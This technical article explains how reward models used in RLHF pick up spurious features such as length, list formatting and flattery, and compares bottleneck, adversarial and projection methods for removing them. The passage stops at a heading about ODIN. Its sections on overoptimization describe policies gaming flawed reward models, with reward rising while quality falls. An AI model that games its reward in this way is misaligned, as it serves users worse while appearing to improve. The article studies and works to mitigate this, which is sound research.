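# Removing unwanted information from reward model representations: bottlenecks, adversaries and projections

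## Reward models, their hidden states and the features they should ignore

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's answer to a prompt a single score, meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and further training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. The reward model computes the score from an internal vector, which also contains information about features other than quality, such as the answer's length, its use of bullet points, and how eagerly it agrees with the user. Researchers have tried to remove such features by compressing the vector, training it against a second network, or subtracting directions from it.

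### From a transformer to a score

Most reward models start as a copy of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers and will later train with reinforcement learning. This model is a transformer that splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, computes a vector at each token, and ordinarily uses that vector to predict the next one. To build a reward model, developers replace the prediction layer with a score head, usually one linear layer with a single output. In the default design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the head takes only the vector at the last token of the prompt and answer together. This vector is the hidden state $h$, and the score is $r = w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ and $c$ are the head's weights and constant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*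 (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, so the score can reflect only the information about an answer that $h$ contains.

The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

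$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and swapped scores a loss of 1.31. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 would lower the loss to 0.05, so training still adjusts the weights for a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

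Reward model training depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the score as an absolute measurement. With a linear head, the gap equals $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $w$ is the head's weight vector and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected answers. The regression can therefore use any feature that differs between the answers and affects the hidden state, including unwanted ones.

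### How length gets into the score

A bias attribute is a feature that predicts the labels but should not by itself affect the score. Length is the most studied example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that always picks the longer answer on three datasets. The rule agreed with the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), 59.6% on Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% on RLCD (synthetic dialogue).

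Even small edges like these lower the loss when the model uses them. If the longer answer is preferred in 63.1% of pairs, a score that depends only on which answer is longer, and puts that answer 0.54 higher, has an average loss of 0.658, against 0.693 for a score that treats all answers alike. The loss has no term that discourages the use of length. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained favoured longer answers far more strongly than their data did. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. When these models were confidently wrong about a training pair, they had mostly scored the longer answer higher.

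Other features show the same amplification. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the content roughly constant. Across length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The human figure comes from 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements per pair, and is perhaps best read as indifference.

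One difficulty is that the preference data do not determine a single score function. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, scores that track quality, length or their sum all rank the pairs identically. Only pairs in which the better answer is not longer can distinguish these scores, and a finite dataset may contain few of them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that comparisons determine the true reward at best up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Unlike confusing length with quality, this ambiguity is harmless, because such a constant does not affect reinforcement learning either. In the tasks studied in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), learned rewards looked close to the true one on the training data but still produced bad behaviour once a policy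 optimized them, and irrelevant features made this more likely.

Whether a reward model's score should ignore length depends on why length predicts the labels. Annotators may want evidence and explanation, which take words. In that case length only accompanies what they value, and they would not rate an answer higher for padding. But annotators may also reward length for itself, perhaps without noticing, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests. A reward model that favours padding would then be predicting its labels correctly, and the case for correcting it would depend on a judgement about what people ought to reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) mentions that some users ask for long answers, and leaves open whether human preference is really independent of length.

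Lamparth and colleagues formalize the distinction by calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. They concede that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious, and that length may appear relevant because many other features vary with it. Rewriting experiments give better evidence because they deliberately vary one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, reward models picked the structured version about as often as people did, which suggests that people like lists for their own sake. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

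Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied the length of correct answers while holding correctness fixed. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a short correct one (171 words) and with a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher. Length bias can therefore favour either long or short answers, so a preference for brevity does not mean the bias has been removed.

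### Measuring what a feature gives away

Information theory offers a scale for statements such as "length predicts the label". Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit; a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

slightly less, because one can guess it better than chance. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. Shuffle the two answers in each preference pair, so that "the first one won" is a fair coin with 1 bit of entropy. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, then knowing which answer is longer leaves 0.88 bits, and the mutual information between length order and label is 0.12 bits. For the 63.1% of RLCD it is 0.05 bits, which is exactly the fall in loss from 0.693 to 0.658 computed above, converted from natural logarithms to bits.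 The training loss pays for a feature according to the information it carries about the label.

Mutual information measures every kind of dependence. If scores peaked at medium length and fell off evenly on both sides, the linear correlation between score and length could be zero while the mutual information was large. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, prefer mutual information to correlation for this reason.

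A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. Expecting a fair coin and getting one that lands heads 70% of the time adds 0.119 bits of surprise per toss. Swapping the coins adds 0.126 bits, so the order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

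Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or direction fitted to hidden states to test whether a feature is readable there. Fein and colleagues build one of the simplest kinds by averaging the hidden states of the verbose answers, subtracting the average for the concise ones, and scaling the difference to length 1. The component of a new hidden state along that direction indicates how verbose the answer is. If a probe guesses an evenly split feature correctly 70% of the time on new data, the hidden state carries at least 0.12 bits about it. A result no better than chance is much weaker evidence, since a more flexible probe might find the feature. A feature can also be readable without affecting the score. If the head's weights $w$ are perpendicular to the length direction, moving the hidden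 state along that direction doesn't change the score.

### What optimization does to a flawed score

During reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, produces answers and shifts toward those that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring this with human judges throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and held out the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

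The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning as $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and further training past the peak lowers the gold score. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and hence a later peak. The set-up is limited for studying bias attributes because the gold model is also a reward model, with the same architecture as the proxies. If the gold model favoured longer responses and passed this bias on through its labels, the bias would count as quality.

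Answer length is an example of this process in real preference data. After reinforcement learning on WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that average answers had grown from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared old and new answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained (27% on RLCD, 53% on Stack). They also trained a WebGPT policy with a formula based on length alone in place of the reward model. This policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may also favour long answers.

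The usual safeguard is a penalty on divergence from the SFT model. The policy maximizes the expected value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability equals its probability under the SFT model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalizing constant. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, and the longer one scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. The penalty restrains all movement away from the SFT model, toward better answers as much as toward longer ones. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping early: the gold score at any given distance from the start stayed the same. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

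### Three ways of taking a feature out

An information bottleneck puts a small, noisy vector between the transformer and the score head, and training penalizes any information the vector retains about the input beyond what predicts the label. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to reward models. It requires no list of unwanted features.

Adversarial methods target an attribute specified in advance. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the hidden state, while the reward model learns to make that prediction fail. One way to do this is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the gradient passed from the second network back to the reward model.

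Projection works on a reward model that has already been trained. A probe finds the direction along which length or hedging varies, and projection subtracts the component along that direction from every hidden state before the head computes the score.

One can instead change the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Bharadwaj and colleagues had more success by adding pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerates the biased feature. Average disagreement with the human majority dropped from 39.4% to 32.5%, though for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and each feature needed its own machine-written rewrites.

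Correcting the final score takes even less work, but the correction has to specify how the score depends on the feature, and the score already combines the feature with everything else about the answer. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the score for each token during reinforcement learning. Answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues argue that edits to the hidden state could likewise push the policy from one bias to another.

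Removing an attribute from the hidden states has a formal advantage, which Li and colleagues use in their derivation. The predicted preference depends on the answers only through their hidden states, so it cannot carry more information about an attribute than those hidden states do. If they carry none, no score head, linear or otherwise, can use the attribute. Complete removal may be unnecessary, since a head can ignore a feature that remains perfectly readable. In data where thorough answers tend to be long, removing every trace of length also removes some of the evidence of thoroughness.

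## What a variational information bottleneck removes, and what it keeps

An information bottleneck has no list of unwanted features, so whether it separates length from quality depends on what its objective counts as relevant.

### Relevance as prediction

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second signal, the target, so what counts as relevant depends on the target. For example, when the signal is speech and the target is the words spoken, the speaker's accent is irrelevant except where it helps identify a word, but it becomes relevant if the target is the speaker's name.

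Write $X$ for the input, $S$ for its code and $Y$ for the target. The bottleneck problem is to choose the encoder that maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the price of each bit that the code retains about the input. This is the convention of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*; Tishby and colleagues attached $\beta$ to the other term, so a large value meant less compression. The encoder receives the input but never the label, so the code cannot carry more information about the label than the input does.

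These quantities can be computed exactly mainly when all the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian. Alemi and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that can be optimized by training a neural network, which is what "variational" refers to. They wrote that their method could discover the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, whereas users of an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, must specify which aspects to ignore. Miao and colleagues make a similar claim for their reward model, InfoRM, whose latent code is supposed to retain "only pertinent features that genuinely reflect human preferences".

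### From the bottleneck to a pairwise loss

InfoRM's derivation starts from a slightly different objective:

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\,|\,Y).$$

Here $X$ is a preference pair, $Y$ records which answer won, and $S$ is the latent code. The conditional term $I(X;S\,|\,Y)$ is the information the code gives about the input once the label is known. Miao and colleagues use it to measure preference-irrelevant information. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) traces this form to Fischer, who introduced it in 2019 as the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck.

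The derivation then drops the condition on $Y$. Because the code depends on the label only through the input,

$$I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S\,|\,Y).$$

The conditional term is therefore never larger than $I(X;S)$, so penalizing $I(X;S)$ instead gives a lower bound on the original objective. This substitution changes little, because penalizing $I(X;S)$ at strength $\beta$ is equivalent to penalizing the conditional term at strength $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.111 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

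The label term needs the probability of each label given the code, which nobody knows exactly. A decoder network supplies an estimate $q(y|s)$. A wrong estimate can only increase the average surprise, so

$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y|s)].$$

The entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, does not depend on the network. Maximizing the rest is the same as minimizing an ordinary prediction loss.

For the penalty, the exact calculation would need the distribution of codes over all possible inputs. The variational method puts a fixed distribution $p_0(s)$, the prior, in its place:

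$$I(X;S) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(s|x)\,\|\,p_0(s))\big].$$

The right-hand side exceeds the information by the KL divergence between the true distribution of codes and the prior. InfoRM's prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions.

The encoder is a language model followed by one linear layer. From the hidden state, this layer computes a mean $\mu_k$ and a noise scale $\tau_k$ for each of the code's $K$ dimensions. The code is

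$$s = \mu(x) + \tau(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

with the multiplication done dimension by dimension. Drawing $\epsilon$ separately, a device known as the reparameterization trick, lets gradients pass through the random code to the encoder's weights. Since the code's distribution and the prior are both Gaussian, the penalty has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k^2 + \tau_k^2 - 1 - \ln \tau_k^2\right).$$

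A dimension with mean 0 and noise scale 1 for every answer carries no information about the answer and adds nothing to the KL term. A dimension with mean 1 and noise scale 0.5 adds 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

A small multilayer network $g$ serves as the score head and turns the code into a score. Putting the scores into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for one pair, where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers:

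$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_c) - g(s_r)\big) + \beta\left(\mathrm{KL}_c + \mathrm{KL}_r\right).$$

Suppose one dimension has mean 1 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, with a noise scale of 0.5 for both. The noise puts the two codes in the wrong order in about 0.2% of draws. The two KL terms add up to 1.64 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 0.16 to the loss. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.69, so a dimension that predicts most labels correctly lowers the loss by more than the KL terms raise it. On the RLCD data, information about which answer is longer lowered the loss by only 0.035. A dimension for length would therefore raise the total loss at this noise scale, though a noisier version would have a smaller KL penalty.

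On the data used to compute it, the average KL is also an upper bound on how much information the code carries about any attribute. If the average were 0.1 bits, the code could hold at most 0.1 bits about length. But a code with enough capacity to predict preferences well can also carry a good deal of information about length.

### How hard the bottleneck compresses

In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues chose $\beta$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and the latent size from 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. In their sensitivity analysis, the largest values, $\beta = 0.1$ and 128 dimensions, performed best. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before, on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data (the win rate).

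In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the method and again found the best win rate at $\beta = 0.1$, this time with Llama2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness data. When $\beta$ was below 0.1, an indicator of overoptimization based on outliers in the latent space rose late in training. The researchers advise against much stronger compression because it could also remove useful information. Win rates help in choosing $\beta$, but they don't measure how much information about length or any other attribute remains in the code.

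Alemi and colleagues estimated how much information their codes retained in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 256 latent dimensions and $\beta = 0.001$, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the upper bound on retained information was between 10 and 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Above $\beta \approx 0.01$, the error rose sharply because the code could no longer distinguish ten classes. The most accurate setting may therefore allow the code to retain much more information than the label requires.

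### Two features and one label

The objective treats a feature according to how well it predicts the label. In a simple example, the answers in each pair are shuffled, as before, and the input consists of two facts, which answer is better and which is longer. The better answer wins 80% of the time and the longer answer 70% of the time. The two facts are independent given the label.

Knowing which answer is better leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label, so quality carries $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits. Length carries 0.119 bits, as computed earlier for a 70% rate. Quality and length favour the same answer in $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of pairs. Their joint entropy is therefore 1.958 bits, which falls to 1.603 bits once the label is known. Together they carry $1.958 - 1.603 = 0.355$ bits about the label, less than the sum of 0.278 and 0.119 because their information overlaps.

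Suppose that a code must either keep a fact exactly or drop it:

| Code keeps | Bits about the label, $I(S;Y)$ | Other bits about the input, $I(X;S\,\vert\,Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Quality | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.355 | 1.603 |

If a code already contains quality, adding length gives it 0.077 more bits about the label and adds 0.881 bits to the penalized term. The best code therefore drops length once $\beta$ exceeds $0.077/0.881 \approx 0.087$. It also drops quality, and becomes empty, once $\beta$ exceeds $0.278/0.722 \approx 0.385$. Between these thresholds, the code contains only quality, which is the intended result. Under the penalty on $I(X;S)$ that InfoRM uses, the corresponding thresholds are about 0.080 and 0.278.

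If the longer answer instead wins 80% of the time and the better answer 70%, the arithmetic is the same with length and quality exchanged. For $\beta$ between 0.087 and 0.385, the best code keeps length and drops quality. Raising $\beta$ cannot correct this, because the code always drops quality before length.

The objective therefore removes information that does not help predict the label. This is equivalent to removing information that should not affect the score only if every bias attribute predicts the labels poorly. Miao and colleagues describe length bias as a clear case of irrelevant information, arguing that annotators value detail and not length itself. But length does predict annotators' choices, and the labels do not include the reasons for those choices. As evidence of filtering, they report that policies trained with InfoRM give shorter answers than those trained with a standard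 reward model. This result describes the policy's behaviour and does not measure what the latent code contains.

### The case for compression, and where it stops

Li and colleagues object that general compression of this kind cannot guarantee less bias, because nothing in the objective explicitly constrains the biased attribute. Their own method, DIR, requires the developer to name the attribute and penalizes information about it. Alemi and colleagues counted having to name the attribute as a burden of the fair autoencoder.

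Many bias attributes are weak predictors of the label, and a bottleneck tends to discard weak predictors first. Because an encoder that can add noise can keep a noisy version of a feature, the break-even value of $\beta$ under the $I(X;S)$ penalty is $(2p-1)^2$ for a two-valued feature that is alone in the code, where $p$ is the rate at which the feature agrees with the label. At $\beta = 0.1$, a feature would have to agree with more than 65.8% of labels to survive. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer won between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time, so a code that recorded only which answer was longer would disappear.

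A weak feature does not need a dimension of its own, however. It can influence a dimension that the code already keeps for something else. Return to the original rates, with quality at 80% and length at 70%, and set $\beta = 0.25$ in the conditional objective. Among all-or-nothing codes, quality alone is best and reaches an objective value of 0.098. The following noisy code with two values does better:

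- When the better answer is also the longer one, the code records that answer 99.4% of the time.
- When they differ, it records the better answer 84% of the time and the longer one 16%.

This code reaches 0.120, compared with 0.104 for the best two-valued noisy code that depends on quality alone. Randomness saves bits, and it harms prediction least on pairs where quality and length point in opposite directions.

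The same holds in the more general case of noisy codes. In the exact solution, the code depends on the input only through the probability of each label given that input. If length changes that probability at a given quality, any optimal code that is not empty also depends on length. The earlier example has a clean threshold of 0.087 only because it ruled out partial codes. An ideal bottleneck produces a coarse version of the best label prediction, including length's contribution.

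A transformer has enough capacity to combine features in this way before the bottleneck. The penalty applies only to the code, so it doesn't directly limit the earlier computation. Ordinary reward models illustrate the problem. They reduce every answer to one number, but in the models that Singhal and colleagues trained, the average correlation between that number and length was still between 0.55 and 0.72.

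The bottleneck also leaves a score head little chance to learn a separate rule for each training answer. Identifying one answer among 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, or 11.5 nats, which would add 1.15 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. Memorizing the label of a pair the model otherwise cannot decide could lower the loss by only 0.69. Alemi and colleagues give a related reason for the robustness of their networks. Small idiosyncratic differences between inputs are hard to pass through the bottleneck because each input maps to a whole distribution of codes.

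This protection is incomplete, because a transformer that has memorized a training pair can give one answer a high code and the other a low one without passing on the identity of either. Miao and colleagues also limit memorization by training the reward model for a single pass over the data. Noise in the code protects better against accidental details of individual answers than against length, because length occurs in every pair and also predicts the label in new data.

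### Labels on pairs, codes for single answers

The derivation treats $X$ as a pair of answers, but the finished reward model encodes each answer separately. The derivation still holds if $S$ is the pair of codes. The two codes have independent noise and are independent under the prior, so the KL divergence for the pair is the sum of their separate divergences. Encoding the answers separately does change the interpretation of the penalty, because a single answer has no label.

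Suppose that answers come in four equally common levels of quality, and that the two answers in a pair are independent. A code that records the level exactly holds 2 bits per answer, or 4 bits per pair. The preference label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so at least 3 of the 4 bits count toward $I(X;S\,|\,Y)$, the quantity that InfoRM treats as preference-irrelevant, even though all 4 bits describe quality. The model needs this detail because it must score each answer without knowing what it will be compared with. The penalty therefore applies to fine distinctions of quality as well as to unrelated content.

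One kind of information that the pairwise version removes for good reason is an offset shared by both answers to a prompt, which has no effect on the predicted preference. Suppose the score head is linear and the two answers' codes have means of 2 and 1 in some dimension. Moving the means to 0.5 and −0.5 leaves the score gap unchanged but reduces the part of the KL penalty that depends on them from 2.5 to 0.25 nats. The penalty therefore pushes the code toward smaller shared offsets. InfoRM's score head is nonlinear, so a shared shift may change the gap somewhat, but the penalty still pushes in the same direction.

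### When the input almost determines the label

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that when the label is a deterministic function of the input, varying $\beta$ does not trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction, and trivial codes achieve every point on the trade-off curve. Both problems persist approximately when the label is almost deterministic.

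For example, suppose a code reveals a one-bit label for a random fraction $a$ of inputs and stays blank for the rest. It carries $a$ bits about the label and the same $a$ bits about the input, and no code can carry more information about the label than about the input. The objective equals $(1-\beta)a$, which is largest at $a = 1$ for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Increasing $\beta$ within that range therefore doesn't change the optimal code, but once $\beta$ exceeds 1, the optimal code is blank. Below 1, the optimal code is a copy of the label, which places no restriction on how the encoder arrives at that label.

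Some reward-model experiments come close to this case. Miao and colleagues' simulations use a fixed gold reward model to rank the answers, so the pair determines the label except in the version where the researchers flip 25% of the labels. Human judgements are noisier, but if each pair appears in the data only once, with one label, a sufficiently flexible network can treat that label as a function of the pair. The code for a single answer cannot contain the label, which depends on both answers, but it can contain a score that reproduces the label when compared with the other answer's score.

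In practice, $\beta$ affects trained networks long before it reaches 1. Alemi and colleagues saw the error rate on MNIST jump at a $\beta$ of about 0.01. An image of a digit nearly always determines its label, so the exact theory would keep the full 3.3 bits at that setting. The discrepancy probably comes from the approximations, because Gaussian codes and a fixed prior make the penalty larger than the information the code carries. The thresholds in the two-feature example may also differ in trained networks, and their closeness to InfoRM's $\beta = 0.1$ is a coincidence.

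### What the generalization bound assumes

Miao and colleagues also support InfoRM with a theorem, which appears in both the 2024 paper and the 2025 extension. It limits the generalization error, the expected difference between a model's loss $R$ on new data and its loss $R_T$ on the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R_T] \le \eta^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^2}{n}\log I(X;S)} \le \eta^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^2}{n}\log |S|}.$$

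Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|S|$ the number of possible latent codes, $L$ the effective number of layers that lose information, and $\eta$ a constant below 1 that reflects this loss of information. The loss function must be sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution whose spread is set by $\nu$. According to the theorem, the gap between training and test loss can be smaller when the latent code contains less information about its input.

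For the proof, the authors cite *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (2022), a paper on estimating a camera's motion. That paper extends its results to other problems with the same objective and the same assumption that the label influences the code only through the input. An earlier bound in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) has similar components, but its information term describes how strongly the learned network depends on its particular training sample, whereas $I(X;S)$ describes how much a code reveals about one input.

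The formula has two problems. InfoRM's Gaussian codes are continuous, so $|S|$ is infinite and the second bound is vacuous unless one rounds the codes to a finite grid. The first bound contains the logarithm of $I(X;S)$, which is negative when the information is below one unit, and the square root then has no real value. That logarithm may be a mistake, because without it the second bound would follow directly from the first, since $I(X;S) \le \log|S|$.

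A corrected formula would still depend on the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by design, because it moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly and that may be rare in the preference data. The theorem also measures error against the labels, regardless of why annotators chose them. If the longer answer wins at the same rate in the training and test pairs, a reward model that scores answers by length alone can have almost no generalization error.

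## Training losses that remove a named feature

An information bottleneck removes length only if length predicts the labels poorly. Developers who know which attribute they want to remove can instead penalize information about that attribute alone. They add a second loss to the usual preference loss, which increases with how much information about the attribute the hidden state or the score contains. Gradient reversal, ODIN and DIR all work this way and differ mainly in how they measure that information.

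### Gradient reversal

Ganin and colleagues described gradient reversal in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). They wanted a classifier trained on labelled data from one domain, such as book reviews, to work in another domain where they had no labels, such as kitchen appliance reviews. To do this, they trained the classifier's internal features so that a second network could not predict an input's domain from them.

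In a reward model, let $\theta$ be the transformer's weights and $w$ the score head's. The adversary is a small network with weights $\psi$ that predicts the bias attribute $b$ from the hidden state $h$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\psi(b\,|\,h)\big],$$

where $q_\psi(b|h)$ is the probability the adversary gives to the attribute's true value. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ for the Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ for the step size, each training step makes three updates:

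$$\begin{aligned}
w &\leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}}{\partial w}\\
\psi &\leftarrow \psi - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \psi}\\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The score head and the adversary each reduce their own loss. The transformer reduces the preference loss but, because of the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, increases the adversary's loss. With a plus sign, this would be ordinary two-task training, and the attribute would become easier to read from the hidden state.

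In code, this adds a single layer between the hidden state and the adversary. The layer copies its input on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so one backward pass computes all three updates. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses this layout in a model that scores job applicants, with one head for the hiring score and another that predicts gender.

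The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the preference loss. At zero the adversary has no effect on the transformer, and at very large values the transformer disrupts the adversary even when this greatly increases the preference loss. Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the signal from an untrained adversary is mostly noise.

### Why the training can be unstable

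The adversary is trained to lower its loss and the transformer to raise it, so training doesn't steadily reduce any single quantity. For example, in one dimension, suppose the attribute is $b = \pm 1$, the hidden state is $h = ub$, and the adversary's log-odds for $b = 1$ are $vh$. The adversary's loss is then $\ln(1 + e^{-uv})$, and the attribute is absent from the hidden state only when $u = 0$.

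With $\lambda = 1$ and no preference loss, one simultaneous step gives

$$u \leftarrow u - av, \qquad v \leftarrow v + au, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{uv}}.$$

Squaring and adding shows that $u^2 + v^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + a^2$ at every step, so the two weights spiral slowly away from $(0, 0)$. From time to time $u$ passes through 0 and changes sign, and the transformer then encodes the attribute in reverse, which preserves just as much information. Against a fixed adversary, reversing the code raises the loss more than erasing it does.

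Suppose instead that the adversary reaches its best $v$ for the current $u$ before each change to the transformer, with a small penalty that keeps $v$ finite. Then $v$ always has the same sign as $u$, and small steps shrink $u$ toward zero. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use this kind of schedule to suppress unwanted knowledge in language models. They train a classifier to convergence, freeze it while they update the model, and retrain it before the next round.

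An adversary can also be too accurate to train the transformer well. The gradient that reaches the transformer is proportional to the probability the adversary assigns to the wrong answer. Once the adversary is right with 99% confidence, the gradient falls to 1% of its maximum, just when the hidden state contains the most information about the feature.

### Reward models with an explicit adversary

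Few published reward models use an explicit adversary, and those that do mostly remove something other than length or style. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), the reward model has separate score heads for two objectives, and an adversary predicts from the latent vector which objective a comparison concerns. The objective stands in for the type of prompt, which the training is meant to remove from the vector. Adding the adversary reduced overfitting and improved accuracy on examples outside the training distribution.

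*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to the original use. Its method, DIAL, uses preference labels from one domain and unlabelled text from another. One head learns preferences from the labelled domain. A second head, called a critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' hidden states, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to match the other. The transformer learns to reduce this distance. A workshop paper, *GUARD*, uses adversarial training to reduce the mutual information between scores and expert-defined categories of harm.

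These examples show that adversarial training can work in a reward model, but they are weak evidence about how well it would work for length. Both answers in a preference pair normally belong to the same domain and respond to the same type of prompt, so knowing the domain doesn't help predict which answer won, and removing it need not reduce accuracy. Length differs within the pair and helps predict the label, so the adversarial loss conflicts with the preference loss.

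### ODIN's length head and quality head

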